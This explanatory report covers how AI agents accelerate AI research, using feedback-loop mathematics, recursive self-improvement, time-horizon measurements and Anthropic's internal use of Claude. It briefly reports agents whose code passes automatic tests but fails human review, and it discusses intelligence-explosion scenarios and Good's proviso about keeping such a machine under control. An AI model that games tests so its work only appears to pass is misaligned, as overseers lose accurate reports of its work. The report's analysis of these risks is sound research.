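# How AI agents in use speed up the building and adoption of more AI agents

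## AI agents, their adoption, and what a feedback loop is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Software companies, researchers and offices already use agents, and some of this use makes more agents easier to build, cheaper to run or harder to do without. For example, an agent that fixes code at an AI company shortens the work on the next model, and the money an agent earns for its maker helps pay for more chips. Economists and AI researchers call these chains of cause and effect feedback loops, and they disagree about how strong they are.

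### From an instruction to a result

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one small job through Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI. A user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", which is the file that introduces a software project to newcomers. Codex combines this request with general instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the folder it is working in, and sends it all to a language model. The model first outputs a request to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command on the user's computer, adds the file's contents to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats, with as many commands as the job takes, until the model outputs a message to the user, in this case that the diagram has been added to the README.

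Definitions of an agent vary by field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, uses four properties without trying to settle the definition: an agent works with little supervision, breaks a broad goal into smaller ones, changes things in its surroundings, and handles different kinds of tasks. In practice, a system must make at least three tool calls without human help and be able to write to a computer, which rules out chatbots that only converse. The index uses words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without implying human-like intention.

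AI agents can take on large tasks. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes how a routine upgrade at the company began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Anthropic's model Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crash to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

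Every agent runs on a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, using large amounts of data. Inference is running the trained model, which happens every time Codex sends it text. Both training and inference use compute, the calculations that specialised chips perform. Agents use a lot of inference because each round sends the model the whole history of the job so far, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

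Developers can get more out of the same chips by improving their methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training compute needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's early model GPT-2.

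Deployment means putting an agent to work, inside or outside the company that made it. Claude's repair of the training jobs was an internal deployment. Lists of public products, such as the AI Agent Index, leave out such work by design, although it bears most directly on the next model. Adoption is the share of people, firms or tasks that use agents, and how heavily they use them. A yes-or-no survey misses how heavily agents are used, because it counts a firm where one engineer tries an agent once a month the same as a firm that gives an agent every bug report.

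### Reinforcing and balancing loops

In a feedback loop, a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. In a reinforcing loop, an increase in something causes it to increase further. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier makes that sound louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until the loudspeaker howls. In a balancing loop, an increase triggers something that limits it. When a room warms up, for instance, the thermostat switches off the heating and the room stops getting warmer.

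Most real systems contain both kinds of feedback loop. The howl stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum power. At Anthropic, agents produced so much more code that human review became a bottleneck.

A reinforcing loop can also level off without any outside restraint. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which released more neutrons. As the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in six-inch steps, the neutron level rose each time and then levelled off. After they drew it out another twelve inches, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes, until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. That last pull changed only the loop's strength, so that each neutron now led, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron.

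### Machines that design better machines

The best-known feedback loop in this field predates any working AI agent. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, sketched it in several papers. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined educating a machine as capable as a great scientist, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed this would happen in 1978, though he acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a limit.

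Later writers quote the version of this feedback loop in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* keeps this proviso.

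Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is doubtful. Even if a machine designs better than people do, its successor may be only slightly better, and the one after that may bring a smaller gain. Yudkowsky quotes a premise from the philosopher David Chalmers that would support Good's claim: an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good's definition doesn't guarantee this. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the loop runs short of something it needs, such as human judgement, data or chips.

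Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term and think he may have coined it, though they could not establish who did. Its meaning has shifted over time. Some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. Favaro and Clark reserve it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, which they say AI cannot yet do. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical work, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) count a gain only if it makes the system better at producing later gains, which excludes programs that merely optimise something repeatedly. The survey finds that systems have met this standard in limited settings, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

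In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. He doubts that a closed system would keep improving, and expects it to converge on the same few ideas without variety from outside. Feedback loops that run through markets and users are open to outside input, because they pass through customers, chip factories, rival companies and human researchers. They also work without any machine redesigning itself. For example, a company can sell its agents' work, spend the income on chips, and train a better model with the same methods. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop and consider it self-evident that it already operates at the level of individual AI firms.

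Yudkowsky cites work that the economist Robin Hanson did well before AI agents existed, on an economy that can turn computers into human-equivalent workers. In Hanson's equations, the world economy doubles in size within months, though no worker is smarter than a human. A loop through markets is therefore a broader idea than Good's, since it can multiply the number of agents, or the work they do, without making them more intelligent.

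### Six loops

Six reinforcing loops lead from agents in use to more agents.

- Research: agents write code and run experiments at the companies that build models, and more capable agents arrive sooner.
- Prices: agents help engineers to run models more cheaply, and at lower prices more tasks become worth giving to an agent.
- Revenue and data: customers pay for agents and leave records of what worked, and developers turn the money into chips and the records into training material.
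- Rivalry: a company that gains from agents, or releases a better one, puts pressure on its competitors to do the same.
- Copying: once a capable agent is available, other developers can download its model, if the maker has published the parameters, or train their own model on its outputs, and so put further agents into use.
- Agents dealing with agents: as more customers and suppliers act through agents, a firm gains more from having an agent that can deal with them.

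Only the research loop resembles Good's argument. The loops also differ in speed. A better training method can spread through a company's software within days, while a data centre takes far longer to build. Cunningham and colleagues focus their estimates on the research loop partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. The loops overlap too. Nearly all of the agents in the AI Agent Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a research gain at any of the three companies that develop them can improve many other firms' products at once.

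### Faster, self-accelerating, more widely used

Discussions of these loops often conflate three claims: that AI progress is faster than before, that it accelerates on its own, and that the use of agents is spreading faster. The second is the strongest claim. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when progress keeps getting faster even though outside inputs, such as human staff and chips, stay fixed. They distinguish this from the full automation of research, which could still run into diminishing returns, and from an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time.

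An AI agent can speed up progress without making it keep accelerating or leading to wider adoption. Suppose a company triples its algorithmic efficiency every year. It then gives its researchers an agent, which it does not sell, and efficiency quadruples every year from then on. Progress is faster than before, but the new pace is steady and nobody outside the company has adopted the agent.

Suppose instead that the company loses half its staff and chips. Efficiency only doubles the next year. With the same reduced staff and chips, it then grows by a factor of 2.2 in the second year and 2.5 in the third, because each new agent does more of the research. Progress now accelerates on its own, although it is still slower than at the start.

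In a final variant, the company stops all research and sells the agent it has. Adoption still speeds up even though the agent does not improve, with 5 per cent of firms using it in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and 40 per cent in the third.

Two of these cases closely resemble scenarios in published work. Cunningham and colleagues model a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other valuable work, so the wider economy is barely affected. Favaro and Clark consider a future in which models stop improving but today's capabilities keep spreading through the economy. They think this is unlikely but would expect major changes even then.

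Each claim needs its own evidence. Favaro and Clark report that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. This supports the first claim. It does not establish the second, because staff and chips were also increasing rapidly. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold a year. The doubling time is not evidence for the third claim, because it does not measure the number of users.

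### Two yardsticks for capability

A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, can no longer distinguish between the strongest models once they score close to 100 per cent. To measure progress over years, the research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Comparing the same models' results across several benchmarks shows which benchmarks are harder, and a model earns a higher index by doing well on the harder ones. For each benchmark, the method fits an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected score at each level of the index.

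The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. A highly specialised model can excel in its field but still score low. Developers can also inflate their models' scores by tuning them to popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

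The other measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human working time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

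When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be four doublings, or a factor of 16. The same progress can therefore look linear on the index and exponential in hours, so a claim that progress is "accelerating" means little unless the scale is given.

Time horizons are also imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, cited in a January article for METR (2026), is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a March analysis, METR (2026) traced much of the uncertainty to the choice of tasks. The set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks alone could often shift a result by a factor of two in either direction. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above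 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which makes it especially hard to compare the strongest models.

The tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a computer can grade them. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than a colleague who knows it well. For work that depends on reading a computer screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

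A longer horizon also does not translate directly into faster research. Calculating the speedup would require records of how long people spend instructing an agent, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the remaining work themselves. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often but reduce that effort by less than half, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

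## How to tell whether a loop speeds up or dies out

The chain reaction in Fermi's reactor grew when each neutron led, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron. Loops in AI research have a similar threshold, which economists express in percentages. Each advance makes the next one easier by improving the AI that helps with research, but also harder by leaving fewer easy ideas to find. Progress keeps getting faster if the first effect is stronger than the second.

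### One loop, three kinds of growth

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, starting at 1, while staff and chips stay constant. In the simplest model of a loop, the speed at which A rises depends only on A itself:

speed of progress = Aᵉ

The exponent e is an elasticity, the percentage change in the speed of progress that results from a 1 per cent rise in A. If e is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in A makes progress about 0.5 per cent faster, and if e is 1.5, about 1.5 per cent faster. A rises in either case, so the useful test is how long each doubling of A takes.

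| Exponent | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | slows down |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | stays steady |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | speeds up |

The growth rate, which is the speed of progress divided by A, explains the pattern. When A reaches 4, the speed has risen from 1 to 2, 4 or 8, depending on the exponent. Dividing by 4 shows that the growth rate, which started at 1, is now 0.5, 1 or 2.

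Growth continues when the exponent is below 1, although Cunningham and colleagues describe it as "fizzling out". With an exponent of 0.5, A gains more and more per unit of time, but its percentage growth rate falls. An exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any small change in the exponent makes the percentage growth rate rise or fall over time.

Exponents below 1 are common because researchers can find each idea only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated training text, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates well below 1 for industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms also find exponents too low for acceleration, unless another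 loop, such as AI's help with research, makes up the difference.

### What would stop a runaway loop

With an exponent of 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. The doubling times (0.59, 0.41, 0.29 and so on) add up to exactly 2, so A would reach infinity at time 2, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

A real system would stop following the equation before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such loops, calls it doubtful that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and lists limits that AI could reach first. A given chip limits what even the best possible algorithm can do. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, and even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world.

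Time also limits the loop. In the equation, a better algorithm speeds up research at once, but developers first have to design, train and test a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. A howling microphone has a generation time too. If it stands 30 metres from the loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, and the volume rises in steps.

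Suppose that each trip around the loop takes half a unit of time and that the exponent is still 1.5. A then goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.4, 4.3 and 8.8. It reaches 8.8 at time 2, when the smooth equation would have reached infinity. Over the next two trips it rises to 22 and then 72. Growth is faster than exponential, because each step multiplies A by more than the last, but A is finite at every moment. A stays finite for any exponent as long as the generation time cannot fall below some minimum.

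A singularity therefore requires trips around the loop to keep getting shorter without limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. In practice, new chips take time to manufacture, no matter how fast their designers think.

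Some loops in AI development are already very short. An agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model stays the same. Developing better methods for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth could plausibly start at a human pace and accelerate as AI shortened the generation time. It would then settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time stopped falling, and finally level off. This path assumes that each trip around the loop multiplies A by about the same factor, which nobody has established.

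### Links multiply and loops add

Cunningham and colleagues split the exponent into parts that AI companies could measure. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Researchers can build on the new methods, but further improvements are harder to find. Together, these two effects might speed up progress by 0.4 per cent. Better algorithms also make AI more capable and so more helpful in the research. If capability rises by 0.8 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up progress by 0.5 per cent, AI's help adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the paper's baseline model.

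A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its links, because each link passes on a proportion of the change it receives. When separate loops all act on the speed of algorithmic progress, their strengths add up, so the total here is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the speed of progress divided by A, so it rises only if a 1 per cent increase in A raises the speed by more than 1 per cent. With a total strength of 0.8, the speed rises by only about 0.8 per cent, and the growth rate falls.

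If agents took over more of the research, so that each 1 per cent increase in capability sped up progress by 0.9 per cent, AI's help would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 per cent, bringing the total to 1.12 per cent. Progress would then keep accelerating even if the company hired nobody and bought no chips, as long as the elasticities stayed that high.

A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference. Suppose new staff and chips alone make progress 10 per cent faster every year. A's growth rate is steady when the speed of progress rises as quickly as A does. Without AI's help, the total is 0.4 and the steady growth rate is about 17 per cent a year, because 0.4 × 17 plus 10 is roughly 17. With AI's help, the total is 0.8 and the steady rate is 50 per cent, because 0.8 × 50 plus 10 is 50. AI has tripled the growth rate, but growth would still slow if the company stopped adding staff and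 chips.

The elasticities can fall. For example, if agents write code faster than the company can run experiments, more capable agents speed up research less. This weakens one link in the loop without breaking it, as does a shortage of human judgement or data.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI will probably improve some parts of model training more than others. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI keeps halving the compute that process uses, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, but never below 50. At first, a 1 per cent efficiency gain in that process reduces the total by about 0.5 per cent. After three halvings, the same gain reduces it by only about 0.11 per cent.

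Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates, then stalls unless AI also begins to improve the other process. A spurt can also end at a natural ceiling. If a routine already runs at half a chip's maximum speed, for instance, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in running models more efficiently, and less with new model architectures, which are harder to test. An early surge on easily checked problems is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

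Cunningham and colleagues model a narrow acceleration, in which only narrow capabilities, those that help improve algorithms, need to feed back into research. Broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy, can lag behind. Suppose the total elasticity for research is 1.2, so that a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by 0.2 per cent. Suppose each such rise also weakens the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent. Each rise then lowers the growth rate of broad capabilities by 0.1 per cent, even though algorithmic progress is accelerating.

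This could happen if ordinary scaling made AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while a shortage of data held it back elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is less clear in practice. Mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check, so they could speed up along with AI research and affect the real economy. A narrow system might also discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

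### When several things grow together

Adding up loops works when only algorithmic efficiency accumulates, but chips and data accumulate too, and each can speed up the growth of the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse networks of this kind, in which research in one sector helps research in others and economic output pays for more research. They arrange the elasticities in a feedback matrix, a table that relates how fast each thing grows to the amount of everything else. Acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1.

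An invented example with two quantities, algorithms and chips, makes the condition easier to see.

| | From 1% better algorithms | From 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve faster by | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Companies add chips faster by | 0.5% | 0.4% |

If algorithms and chips both rise by 1 per cent, algorithms improve 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 per cent faster, and companies add chips 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 per cent faster. Both speeds rise by less than the quantities themselves, so percentage growth slows down. The common factor, 0.9, is the dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the feedback in the whole system once algorithms and chips rise in a stable proportion to each other.

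If chips matter more to research, so that the 0.3 becomes 0.5, the stable proportion becomes a rise of about 0.82 per cent in chips for every 1 per cent in algorithms. Algorithms then improve 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 1.01 per cent faster. Companies add chips 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.83 per cent faster, which is about 1.01 times the 0.82 per cent rise in chips. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore about 1.01, just above the threshold.

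No single loop has a strength close to 1. Algorithms return 0.6 of a push directly to themselves, chips return 0.4, and the loop from algorithms to chips and back has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their combined strength exceeds 1 because part of a push that reaches chips circulates there before it returns to algorithms. Someone who measured each loop separately would wrongly conclude that growth must slow down.

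However, barely passing the threshold would be hard to notice. At 1.01, a thousandfold improvement in algorithms raises their growth rate by only about 7 per cent, while at 0.9 it halves that rate.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if tasks are automated fast enough, so the argument depends heavily on the pace of automation. The simulated singularity is subject to the same physical limits as any other.

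Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to algorithms, data and three uses of compute: training, experiments and running AI researchers. The loop from sales to chips to better models could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself, without passing through algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the full condition, and testing it would require five more elasticities.

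### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = potential gain × share that gets through ÷ hardening

The potential gain is how much a small advance in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Some of this gain is lost, for example when agents' results fail tests or wait for human review. Hardening is how much harder the advance makes further progress. A number above 1 means small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and a number below 1 means they shrink.

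The earlier example of algorithmic efficiency fits this formula. Without AI's help, a 1 per cent advance speeds up progress by only 0.4 per cent, which is 0.6 short of what steady growth requires, so hardening is 0.6. If AI's potential gain is 0.8 and half of it gets through, the reproduction number is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. If 90 per cent gets through, it is 1.2. The first case is below the threshold of 1 and the second is above it, as with the earlier totals of 0.8 and 1.12. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition.

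In this example, faster review and testing could push a company past the threshold without a more capable model, so the threshold is not a level of intelligence. People may also remain in the loop if they assess and use AI's contributions efficiently. Even highly autonomous agents achieve little if their work isn't used in the next model.

The formula does not include the number of researchers or chips. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling both makes progress faster, but it scales the gains and the hardening equally. A large company with a reproduction number of 0.67 can therefore advance much faster than a small one with 1.2, so the speed of progress does not show whether improvements amplify themselves.

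A long cycle also makes it harder to tell whether a loop is speeding up or dying out. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a half-year cycle, a small improvement grows by at most 20 per cent per cycle, or 44 per cent a year, however many researchers the company employs. If the reproduction number is just above 1, the growth is far slower and at first looks like ordinary acceleration.

Burtsev illustrates this by simulating how long AI takes to reach broad human competence and then far surpass it. Without feedback, AI reaches these milestones after 24 and 96 years. With a reproduction number that always stays below 1, it reaches them after about 21 and 74 years, so feedback brings the later milestone forward by 22 years without ever amplifying itself. In another simulation, the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human competence, and the milestones arrive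 after about 13 and 25 years. With much stronger feedback, both arrive within five years, less than six months apart.

Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and had no direct measurements of the strength of the feedback or of how quickly research becomes harder, so these dates are not forecasts. The simulations do show that a short period above the threshold can have lasting effects, and that feedback below it can still bring powerful AI forward by decades.

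The reproduction number can also describe several companies together. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.8 of a further improvement there and 0.3 at the other. Neither company could sustain growth alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In Burtsev's simulations, companies that share more but invest less take 9.8 years to reach human competence, compared with 9.0 for intense global competitors. But they reach the higher milestone sooner, in 12.6 years compared with 13.4. Sharing is only part of the explanation, because Burtsev also assumed that the companies that share more had cycles half as long.

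### How far a measurement reaches

Burtsev recommends tracking how much each advance in AI research capability contributes to the next one, and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Benchmark scores alone don't measure either of these.

Even a good measurement describes only the present. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration by whether growth is speeding up at a given moment, and would consider even a temporary case notable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a stricter definition, which requires the growth rate to keep rising in proportion as technology advances without limit. A six-month spurt could meet the first definition but not the second. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, also warns that gains over a few generations need not continue. A larger improvement in one generation does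 not necessarily shorten the next, and checking new systems may require more resources.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. For example, growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months would be faster than exponential, but would never produce a singularity if they kept rising by 10 percentage points a month. The study recommends also tracking whether the elasticity is rising and how far the generation time can fall, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their training cycles take.

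## How much agents speed up the building of new models

METR estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. It reached this estimate after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. The true speedup could be well below or above that, and outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress.

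### From an idea to a finished model

As late as 2023, people at Anthropic typed code and documents on laptops, much as they would at any other technology company. According to Anthropic, its staff began that year to ask chatbots for short pieces of code to copy into their editors. From 2025, it says, agents wrote and edited code themselves, sometimes whole files, and they now also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. How much agents do still varies greatly between steps of model-building.

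Agents are weakest at the first step of work on a model, deciding what to try. Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment, but Anthropic still finds large gaps when Claude has to choose the goal. Anthropic compares these kinds of work to stages of a career at the company. A newcomer repairs an export button that someone has reported as broken. A more experienced employee is given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

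Training methods help explain the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is vague or slow to confirm.

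Agents do better at the smaller choices within a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Daily research consists largely of such choices, although in these sessions someone had already chosen the project.

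Agents have taken over programming more completely than any other step. According to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's June report, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was below 10 per cent before the company began testing its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Infobae, citing Anthropic's filing to go public, reported that the share was over 90 per cent by September 2026.

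Engineers increasingly direct and review this code instead of writing it line by line. Their review still matters: in a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent agents that had passed the automatic tests.

Agents have also made experiments faster to set up. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. In one AI safety project, agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and ran them all. They closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The result is impressive, but the problem suited agents because the size of the gap gave them a number to improve.

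Much of the work on training data is also programming, such as filtering text, removing duplicates and writing practice tasks with automatic graders, so the same tools should help with it. It is unclear how much they have helped, because METR's assessment includes no separate speed-up for any stage of model training.

Humans still do most of the work of training, but agents already help with repairs. Claude, for example, traced the crashing training jobs to a debugging option. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon.

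The final step is to test what the new model can do. Agents can run existing tests, but designing good ones is harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that, for their November update, they had models design new evaluations and asked METR's staff to score them. The staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that depends on judgement.

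Anthropic has tried to combine all these steps into one number, estimating in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how accurately those models distinguish leading a piece of work from assisting with it.

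The share of work that agents do also differs from the speed-up it produces. If a team hands 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work to agents, spends no time on that part, and does the rest at its old pace, it finishes in 74 per cent of the original time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because agents also help with the work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

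### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic's research appears to have sped up less than its code output. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the company's filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much as in 2024. If research had sped up as much as code output, it would have become over five times faster between the two quarters. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved by a factor of about two over the whole year.

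The amount of code can grow faster than research advances because programming is only part of a researcher's job, which also includes reading results, discussing them and deciding what to do next. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips. People with agents also write code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. An engineer might build a separate display for each of twenty experiments, where a single spreadsheet would once have been enough.

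Lines of code are a poor measure of output, since a good engineer sometimes improves a program by deleting a thousand of them. One agent may solve a problem in 50 lines and another in 500, and the longer solution may be worse because someone will have to maintain the extra code.

A large enough increase in code is still some evidence of higher productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from the eightfold figure and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. The argument assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

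A simple model with invented numbers shows how such an argument works. Suppose coding and all other work matter equally, so research output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else. If agents write eight times as many lines of code and the other work is unchanged, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. But if agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output doubles. The result therefore depends on how wordy the agents' code is, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

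Doubling each researcher's output would not double the speed at which models improve, because researchers share a limited number of chips and ten quick experiments can produce no useful results.

### Feeling faster

Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable, as a METR trial with early-2025 tools shows. Software developers worked on real tasks, with AI use randomly allowed or disallowed. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed that it was making them faster. METR also gave some of the tasks to an agent working alone. Its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

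Agents have improved so much since then that the 19 per cent slowdown is out of date, and METR called it a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. The gap between how long the work took and how long developers thought it took is more lasting evidence. People may notice the typing they are spared more than the time they spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes.

Such trials have also become harder to run. Developers who rely on agents may not submit a task if they might be randomly assigned to do it by hand. The tasks they withhold are likely to be the ones where agents help most, so a trial without those tasks would underestimate the benefit.

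In February 2026 Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code to find out whether they could put an upper limit on the productivity gain. Transcripts suit an upper limit better than an estimate because the apparent savings can be overstated. If an agent spends ten minutes on a chart that would have taken a person three hours, the saving looks large, but perhaps nobody would have made the chart without the agent.

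Surveys inside AI companies have further weaknesses. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help argue that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

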